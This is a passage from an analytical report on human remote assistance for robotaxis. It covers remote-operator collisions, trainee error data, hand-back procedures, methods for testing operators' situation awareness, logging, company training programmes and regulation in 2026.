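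The companies' strongest reply is that the car still handles collision avoidance itself. If a child had stepped out in Austin, the car would probably have detected the child and braked, so a supervisor's wrong answer is much less dangerous than a steering mistake. But traffic has to stop for school buses because a child can appear too close for any driver to brake in time, and a car at 20 mph covers nearly 9 metres every second.

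A company could require a second agent to agree before an answer releases a car from a stop required by law, but not when an answer keeps a car waiting, because a mistake there causes some delay. If two agents each made mistakes 1 per cent of the time, independently, both would be wrong in 0.01 per cent of cases. The gain would be smaller in practice because two people looking at the same unclear picture would often make the same mistake.

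### Collisions while a remote operator was driving

A remote driver's mistake reaches the steering and brakes directly, without the ADS interpreting it first. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* summarises an analysis by Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, of the reports that Tesla files with NHTSA. The details below are therefore second-hand. Of 36 reports about Tesla's robotaxis, five describe a collision after a remote operator had taken control.

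| When and where | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A safety operator could not get the car moving, and the remote operator drove it over a kerb into a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The car hit a construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May, Houston | The car hit a tree stump | Not given |
| August 2026, Dallas | The car hit a parked SUV while passing between it and a concrete mixer truck | 0.4 mph |
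| August 2026, Austin | The car hit a dumpster while passing between it and a utility pole | 1 mph |

All four known speeds are below the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Senator Markey. The limit presumably helps keep the damage small, and the two August reports record only property damage and no passengers in the cars.

None of the five cars hit anything moving. The operators did not need to predict what other traffic would do, but they did need to judge the car's width and its distance from a fixed object, which is difficult from a camera picture. Transmission delay is an unlikely explanation for the slowest collisions, because at 0.4 mph a car moves only about 5 centimetres in 300 milliseconds.

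These reports do not give a collision rate, because Tesla does not disclose how often its remote operators take control. Five collisions in 500 interventions would be a rate of 1 per cent, which would be alarming for such a simple task, but the rate would be 0.01 per cent if there were 50,000 interventions. Comparing the rate with that of ordinary driving would also be unfair, since remote operators mostly take over when a car is already stuck, often in a tight space.

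### What remote drivers get wrong

Better data exist for people who drive remotely all the time. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied 25 trainees at Vay, which runs a car-sharing service with remotely driven cars and employs Hans. The trainees drove 14,292 kilometres in Las Vegas, in daylight and dry weather, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph. A safety driver sat in the car and took control 183 times because of something the trainee did or failed to do. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

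| Reason for taking over | Interventions | Share involving trainees with under 200 km of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Late or poor response to other road users or obstacles | 69 | 71% |
| Leaving the lane | 41 | 83% |
| Braking too late for a sign or signal | 35 | 77% |
| Traffic light changing to red | 14 | Not given |
| Other | 24 | Not given |

Safety drivers took over for one of the three most common reasons about once every 38 kilometres with trainees who had driven less than 200 kilometres remotely, and once every 290 kilometres with those who had driven further. Hans and Adamy conclude that trainees learn most within the first 400 kilometres or so. However, some of the improvement may be due to weaker trainees leaving, which would improve the average even if nobody learned anything. All 25 trainees contributed to the early figures, but only 16 contributed to those beyond 500 kilometres.

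The least experienced trainees braked too late for a sign or signal 27 times, although in 25 of those cases they had already called it out. They knew they had to stop but misjudged the braking, perhaps because they could not feel the car slow down. A remote driver can therefore have good situation awareness and still drive badly, which is one more reason to prefer advice to taking control when advice is enough.

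Low speed did not prevent mistakes either. Of the interventions for other road users or obstacles, 61 per cent happened below 6 mph, and two-thirds of them at junctions. Of those for leaving the lane, 44 per cent happened below 6 mph. A speed limit such as Tesla's therefore reduces the consequences of mistakes more than their number. The figures don't show that slow driving is riskier, because the paper doesn't report how much of the driving was that slow, and cars go slowly where the driving is hard.

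Most of the mistakes were mild. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, graded the same 183 interventions by severity, so this second paper is not independent evidence. In 104 of them, other road users would have had to react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre, or the trainee would have committed a minor traffic violation. Only two carried a significant chance of damage to the vehicle. The safety drivers judged when to take over, and nobody can know what would have happened if they had waited.

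The second paper also reports harsh manoeuvres by 20 remote drivers over 2,644 kilometres, including 558 cases of hard braking and 979 of hard acceleration. (It gives a total of 1,646 events, but its subtotals add up to 1,679.) In a survey of 19 remote drivers, 58 per cent named braking as a challenge. More experienced drivers described ways to manage it, such as lifting off the accelerator several metres before they thought they needed to brake.

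On-call remote drivers may never get that much practice. If each intervention at a robotaxi company covers 50 metres, a driver would need 8,000 of them to reach 400 kilometres. Vay's trainees had also followed the road from the start of the trip, whereas an on-call driver begins in the middle of a situation the software could not handle. A company that allows remote driving as a last resort therefore needs to provide most of its drivers' practice in a simulator or on a closed course.

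### Handing back

After remote driving, hand-back transfers control, because the ADS has to start driving again. After remote assistance, the ADS has been driving all along, so hand-back marks the point at which the supervisor can stop paying attention. In both cases, the supervisor should leave only when the ADS has correctly interpreted the supervisor's answer and can continue without help.

The car can confirm what it understood by repeating the agent's answer and saying what it is about to do, such as "Left lane closed. Moving into the right lane." In Austin, a message such as "No active school bus signals. Passing the bus" would have given the agent a chance to notice the mistake. The message should say what the car will do, because "answer received" would appear whether the answer was right or wrong.

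Watching the first manoeuvre can help the supervisor catch a misunderstanding about the cones, which should become obvious once the car turns its wheels towards the wrong lane. This helps only if the supervisor can stop the car quickly. Colley and colleagues list the lack of a quick "delete and stop" function as a limitation of their system.

Watching also takes time. If 70 agents spend 40 seconds on each request instead of 30, they can answer 6,300 requests an hour instead of 8,400. A company could save much of that time by having agents watch only when their answer lets the car do something the ADS had doubts about. An agent would keep watching a car that is passing a school bus, but could leave one that will wait for a delivery van to move. Tener and Lanir suggest that an operator might help another car while the first carries out a command. That would shorten the queue, but if the first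 car went wrong, the operator would probably miss it.

**The display should state who is responsible.** Tener and Lanir's tablet always showed whether the "Vehicle", "Remote Assistant" or "Remote Driver" was in control. One participant thought that control had passed to the passenger, and others found the scheme hard to follow on still screens. While an assistant is advising, the ADS is responsible for driving safely, but somebody also has to be responsible for whether the advice is true, and the label doesn't show who. If a car proposes a bad path and an assistant approves it, the fault could lie with the assistant, the company that supplies the fleet-management software or the vehicle's manufacturer. Colley and colleagues raise this question but don't answer it.

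Some participants in the Scania study were unsure when a truck could take over again, and Colley and colleagues designed their system partly to remove this uncertainty. When a car could drive on alone, it displayed a message, and its request disappeared shortly afterwards. They did not test the system without the message, so the message's effect is unknown. After remote driving, the simplest safe arrangement is probably to stop the car before handing back control, so that nobody has to work out who is steering while it moves.

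**Agents should record unresolved hazards.** Once the car has passed the cones, the worker with the stop sign is still there, and the next car's request may go to an agent who doesn't know about the worker. A short note attached to the location, such as "worker directing traffic by hand, 14:20", would help that agent. An outdated note is worse than none, so the note should expire after a while.

Companies already keep records, but mainly to review what happened. Aurora says in its reply that recording starts as soon as a specialist opens the assistance tool, and that each session is linked to that person. May Mobility adds every proposal to the vehicle's log and records its agents' screens, which would show afterwards what an agent had been looking at. Motional says that plans its agents have reviewed can become training data for the software. If an agent approves a bad plan and nobody notices,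 the software could learn to repeat it, so these plans need checking before the company trains the software on them.

| Hand-back step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Confirm what the vehicle understood | No direct test; experts found it unclear what one command would do |
| Watch the first manoeuvre | No direct test; the need follows from how an ADS may treat an area that a human has marked as drivable |
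| State who is responsible | A study on still screens, where some experts found the labels confusing |
| Announce when the vehicle can continue alone | Participants in one simulator study were unsure about this; a later system added a message but did not test its effect |
| Record unresolved hazards | None for notes to the next agent; companies keep logs for review |

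## Testing whether supervisors are aware enough

A company can record every answer an agent gives but not what the agent understood, so researchers measure awareness indirectly, by asking people questions, tracking their eyes or scoring their work. They developed most of these methods for pilots and air traffic controllers, who follow a situation for a long time, and each method works less well when the whole task lasts twenty seconds.

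### Five ways to measure awareness

The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens, asks what was happening and compares the answers with the truth. At the cones, the questions could be:

- **Level 1, perception:** Where was the worker standing?
- **Level 2, comprehension:** Which lane do the cones close?
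- **Level 3, projection:** Will the oncoming van reach the narrow stretch before the car has left it?

Francis Durso and colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which an experimenter asks people similar questions while they work, with the screens still on. The person first signals that they are ready, and the experimenter times the answer from then. A quick answer suggests that the person already knew it or knew where to look.

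In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate themselves afterwards. The short version combines their understanding of the situation (U), the demand it made on their attention (D) and the attention they had available (S):

SART score = U − (D − S)

With ratings from 1 to 7, the score runs from −5 to 13, the same range as in Schrank and colleagues' test with 34 engineers.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses in a short request |
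|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | What the person remembers at the freeze | How awareness grew before that moment, and facts the person could have checked at a glance |
| SPAM | How quickly the person can find an answer | What they would have noticed without the question, which also uses up part of the request |
| SART | How aware the person felt | Anything they didn't know they had missed |
| Eye tracking | Where the person looked, and when | Whether they understood what they saw |
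| Task performance | Whether the answer was right, and how long it took | Lucky guesses, and hazards that made no difference to the answer |

In its usual form, SAGAT is poorly suited to on-call work. Endsley advised experimenters not to freeze a simulation in its first three to five minutes, so that people have time to build up an understanding of the situation. An on-call assistant has usually finished by then, and a company needs to measure how that understanding builds up. The company could instead stop different trials 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds after the first picture appears and ask one question each time. Over many trials, this would show how fast awareness grows. The questions would have to vary, or people would learn to look only for what the tester asks about.

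Eye tracking is most useful for explaining a wrong answer. An agent who never looked at the worker may need a better screen layout, while one who looked and misread the hand signal probably needs training.

### Does awareness explain mistakes or rename them?

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem down into measurable parts. Explanations that use these terms can also be circular. If an investigator infers that an agent lost awareness from the agent's wrong answer, then "lost awareness" can't explain that answer, and no evidence could show that the investigator is mistaken.

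Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concept of situation awareness in 2008, arguing that awareness differs from performance and that researchers can check it against the actual state of the world. The concept also helps with diagnosis, because poor awareness and excessive workload call for different remedies.

Dekker and Hollnagel's objection holds when someone infers a loss of awareness from the mistake itself. Saying that the agent in Austin "lost situation awareness" adds nothing to the fact that the agent answered "No" about a school bus with its signals on. The objection is much weaker when a tester measures awareness separately. Vay's trainees sometimes braked too late for signs that they had already called out, so people can be aware of something and still respond badly to it.

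A company should base its pass mark on what remote assistants do, by limiting wrong answers, missed hazards and slow responses. No study described here shows that assistants who get, say, 80 per cent of SAGAT questions right give fewer wrong answers on the road, so a pass mark of 80 per cent on those questions would be arbitrary. Awareness questions can still help to find out why someone failed. The test needs scenes in which missing something makes the answer wrong, because otherwise an assistant who missed it would pass along with one who saw it.

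### Designing the test

Correa-Jullian and colleagues list factors that affect remote operators, which are a starting point for choosing the test conditions. They include task complexity and ambiguity, task switching, latency, interface design, stress and perceived urgency. The researchers adapted the list from research on control rooms and have not measured how much each factor matters for driverless cars, so a company would have to measure that for its own service.

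The scenes should come from the company's own records where possible.

| Kind of scene | Example | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cones plainly close the left lane | Answers correctly without delay |
| Rare | A police officer directs traffic under dark signals | Works out the gestures, or passes the request to someone who can |
| Misleading | The car asks about the left lane while a worker stops traffic in the right one | Reports the worker |
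| Wrong proposal | The car suggests a path through the closed lane | Rejects the path |
| Bad picture | The video froze before the worker raised a palm | Notices that the picture is old and waits |

Wrong proposals must be fairly uncommon in the test. If half of the car's proposals are bad, agents will soon check every one more carefully than they might at work. One in twenty is a reasonable compromise, though probably still far more than in service. The company should also count how often agents reject good proposals, since someone who rejected everything would catch every bad one. Giving a second group the same scenes without proposals would show how many mistakes the proposals cause.

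Participants in Schrank and colleagues' study knew every scene in advance. In a better test, agents would sit at their usual desks, outside the live pool, and receive requests without warning at irregular intervals. Some requests should come after half an hour with none.

The test video should reproduce the delays in the company's logs, including freezes and minutes when the connection was poor, because a constant average delay is easier to cope with. Testers should score each answer against the scene at the moment the answer would take effect, not when the agent clicks. Recorded video is enough for questions about a stationary scene, but testing how well agents draw paths or drive remotely requires a simulator in which the car and the traffic respond to their input.

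Some requests should arrive just as the agent finishes another, with cones that look similar but close the opposite lane from the one closed in the previous request. If the company lets an agent handle two cars at once, the test has to include that too.

Each agent should take one part of the test in the first hour of a real shift and another in the last hour. Half of the agents should take the late part first, so that practice doesn't hide the effect of tiredness. The companies already have rules on breaks and fatigue during long shifts, and these trials would show how well people actually work at the end of one.

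The test also needs correct answers set in advance. Several experts could decide these independently, using the full recording and what happened next. They will disagree about some scenes. It is better to keep those scenes, accept "cannot tell" as a correct answer for them and report their results separately, because dropping them would remove some of the hardest scenes from the test.

### How many trials are enough

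Suppose agents complete 3,000 independent trials without a mistake. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no mistakes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

After n trials without a mistake, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. If the agents make no mistakes in 3,000 trials, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. If they make one mistake, they need about 4,750 trials to support the same limit.

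That may not be strict enough for a large fleet. At the 3,000 requests an hour assumed earlier for Waymo, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean three wrong answers an hour, though the cars would reject some of them. The test can also fail good agents. A team with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 trials, and would then fail if the company required a perfect score.

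At 40 seconds each, 3,000 trials take 33 hours, not counting the quiet periods. No company will ask every agent to do that many, so the trials will be divided among a group and the result will describe the group as a whole. If 30 agents each do 100 trials without an error, the upper limit on any one agent's error rate is still about 3 per cent.

The trials may not be independent either. If all 30 agents see the same 100 scenes, the test yields 3,000 answers but covers only 100 scenes. Suppose 2 per cent of real scenes would fool nearly everyone. A random set of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of including none of these scenes, and the agents could then get a perfect score.

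Easy scenes make the result even more misleading. If one trial in twenty contains a wrong proposal, 3,000 trials include 150 of them. If supervisors make no mistakes on those 150, the upper limit on their error rate for wrong proposals is about 1 in 50, compared with the headline figure of 1 in 1,000. If one in five live requests were that hard, supervisors with the same perfect score could still answer 1 request in 250 wrongly, or 12 an hour in the example.

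A company can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each kind of scene and weighting the results by how often each kind occurs in service. It then has to update the weights as those frequencies change. Motional's cars request help with static obstacles far less often than in 2022, so a test with the 2022 mix would consist mostly of requests that are now rare.

### What to log

A test covers only the scenes its designers thought to include. Logs from live work can show the others, but only if they record each stage separately.

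| Stage | Time stamps | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The ADS detects a difficulty; the request goes out | Question, reason, proposed plan, place and software version |
| Waiting time | The alert appears; an agent opens the request | Opened, missed, reassigned, or solved by the car first |
| Connection | The camera takes the first frame; the frame appears on the screen | Freezes, lost frames and the age of the picture |
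| Orientation and decision | The agent first changes a view; first enters something; sends the answer | What was on the screen, and the answer |
| Return and check | The answer arrives; the ADS decides; the car moves | Accepted, changed, delayed or rejected, and why |
| Hand-back | The agent leaves | Any collision, complaint or new request in the next few minutes, and whether a reviewer thinks the answer was right |

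Orientation time ends when the supervisor understands the scene, a moment that logs can't record exactly. The nearest substitute is the time from the first frame to the supervisor's first input, but a supervisor may click before understanding the scene or well after.

Logs alone also can't show whether the car needed help. In its filing on the San Francisco blackout, Waymo noted that without an expert reviewing the stop by hand, nobody can be certain in every case that remote assistance was necessary. A company could have experts review every request that ended badly, plus a random sample of all requests. Without the random sample, wrong answers that caused no trouble would go unnoticed.

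To judge an agent's awareness, reviewers need to see what the agent saw. According to its letter, May Mobility records agents' screens, but after a session ends it does not keep the raw data it streamed to them. The screen recordings are probably more useful for this than the raw data.

Percentiles make the resulting times much easier to interpret. In this invented example, two centres each answer 1,000 requests:

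| | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| Times from request to answer | 600 take 12 s, 300 take 20 s, 100 take 28 s | 900 take 8 s, 80 take 35 s, 20 take 300 s |
| Average | 16 s | 16 s |
| 50th percentile | 12 s | 8 s |
| 95th percentile | 28 s | 35 s |
| 99th percentile | 28 s | 300 s |

The averages are identical and the median favours Centre B, but 20 of its cars waited five minutes. Only the 99th percentile shows them.

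Even that figure can hide a very bad hour if it covers a long period. A fleet with 3,000 requests an hour produces about 2.2 million in a month. An hour with 12,000 requests makes up about half of 1 per cent of that total, too little to determine the monthly 99th percentile. Companies should therefore also report their worst hour. They should include requests that the cars solved while waiting, because the longest waits may otherwise be left out for never having been answered.

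### Training and certification in the companies' letters

The letters to Senator Markey describe how the companies prepare people, in very different amounts of detail.

| Company | Training before live work | How people qualify | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coursework, shadowing, assisted and hands-on practice | Skill assessments and performance reviews | Performance metrics; investigations of user errors |
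| May Mobility | Multi-day bootcamp, simulations, then supervised work with live vehicles | Standard scoring of knowledge and simulator performance | Database reviews; managers watch live shifts |
| Motional | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised work | Not stated | Success and speed in resolving requests; continuing training |
| Nuro | Not described | "Structured qualification programs" | Continuing performance monitoring |
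| Tesla | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, then simulated cases | A passing score and a team lead's approval | Random audits of cases; coaching off active duty |
| Waymo | Lectures, shadowing, simulations and supervised live work | A separate test for each type of request | Sampled events, monthly coaching, recertification |
| Zoox | Not described in detail; more when tools or service areas change | Not stated | Regular tests and audits |

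Waymo describes the most specific system, in which software gives each agent only the tools that the agent has passed a test for, so a supervisor can't assign someone a task they haven't trained for. Applicants also take colour-vision and spatial-recognition tests, which are relevant to interpreting an unfamiliar street on a screen.

The letters give no basis for judging whether longer courses get better results. None states a pass mark, the share of trainees who fail, or how often qualified agents give wrong answers. None mentions testing agents with incorrect proposals.

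The companies also treat mistakes differently. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. Tesla temporarily removes an agent for coaching if an audit finds a gap in knowledge. Interiano says Aurora investigates how an error happened and may change its tools or procedures. Waymo's rule protects passengers, but it gives agents a reason not to report mistakes that nobody else noticed. Aurora's approach is more likely to uncover a confusing screen that would mislead other agents.

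### What Waymo's audit could establish

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme. The auditors spent several days at a site and examined training and working practices. According to Waymo, they confirmed that its policies and practices follow an industry best practice for remote assistance. Waymo adds in its letter that the audit covered cybersecurity and checked whether the agents' work counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving.

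The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) is an industry programme affiliated with SAE. Its best practice (AVSC, 2023) defines remote assistance, describes how to set it up, lists example triggers for requests and offers "suggestions on training to be considered". Companies can follow such suggestions in many ways, some much better than others. The magazine SAE Update (2024) reports that every AVSC member must agree before the consortium publishes a best practice, which probably makes it hard to include anything a member would find difficult to meet.

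An audit of procedures is still useful because it can show that the training course exists, that agents take it and that the daily work matches the manual. It can't show how often agents are right, how quickly they understand a scene or whether they would notice a bad proposal. Waymo's account gives no such results. Two months after the announcement, one of its agents gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. A single mistake doesn't discredit the audit, but it illustrates that a sound procedure doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

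In August, AVSC (2026) published a second best-practice document, this time on training and human factors. It covers qualification, evaluation after training, refresher and remedial courses, performance measurement, interface design and operators' well-being. The document is much closer to what a test of awareness needs, but Waymo's audit came too early to use it, and following it is voluntary.

### Rules in late 2026

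California has the most detailed rules in the United States, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* lists licensing qualifications, permits and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants, along with wider reporting of collisions and mileage. Some provisions took effect immediately and others later. The emergency-response provisions have applied since 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

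The rules require a response within 30 seconds to calls from first responders, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This requirement would have covered city dispatchers' calls to Waymo during the San Francisco blackout, but it does not limit how long a car may wait for an agent.

Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must still meet the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements. Another law, SB 1246, will allow local penalties when a vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. It also requires stronger operator support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The penalties give companies a financial reason to shorten the worst waits but don't prescribe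 a method.

The DMV can also restrict a company's operations. Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that in November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's vehicles from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents.

Texas tightened its robotaxi rules in 2026 after vehicles blocked first responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes requirements for licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. Like California's 30-second limit, these requirements mainly address what happens when a vehicle gets in the way.

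**Germany** regulates technical supervisors as well as companies. Supervisors need the engineering qualification mentioned earlier, and the Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle's keeper to store data when a supervisor intervenes, including connection details such as latency and bandwidth. The Act does not set a maximum latency in milliseconds, but an investigator could use the stored data to find out what the latency was.

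The UK's framework is not yet complete. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, licensed operators will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems on journeys without a user in charge. Much of the detail depends on later regulations, and the government's published aim was to have the whole framework working in the second half of 2027. BSI (2023), the national standards body, defines the term "remote assistance" to exclude driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention, but this definition is not law.

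UN rules are also unsettled on this point. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to explain that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean support for an ADS that continues to do all the driving. The proposal calls this a developing area and refers readers to the AVSC's 2023 best practice, among other documents.

The international standard ISO 7856 comes closest to covering the whole request. It includes requirements for latency, the distance error that latency causes, logging and test procedures, and a clause on how a remote assistant responds to a request (ISO, 2025). But it applies only to low-speed automated vehicles, and it binds a company only if a law or contract adopts it.

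| Subject | Binding rules | Voluntary standards and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | California: 30 seconds for first responders' calls | ISO 7856, for low-speed vehicles |
| Latency | Germany: keepers must store it | ISO 7856; Senator Markey's planned bill |
| Qualifications and training | California and Germany | AVSC's 2026 best practice; the planned bill |
| Reporting and records | California: collisions, mileage and stoppages; Germany: data on interventions; US: crashes | ISO 7856; the planned bill |

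**US federal law** has no general standard for remote assistance. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and Zoox has further training and reporting duties as a condition of its federal exemption. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill with standards for agents' location, latency and qualifications and "robust reporting requirements". NHTSA has also asked for comments on its updated framework for automated vehicles, and city transport officials responded in NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026). The framework would be a good place to require percentiles for each stage of a request and error rates for each kind of scene, which companies could report without revealing how their software works.
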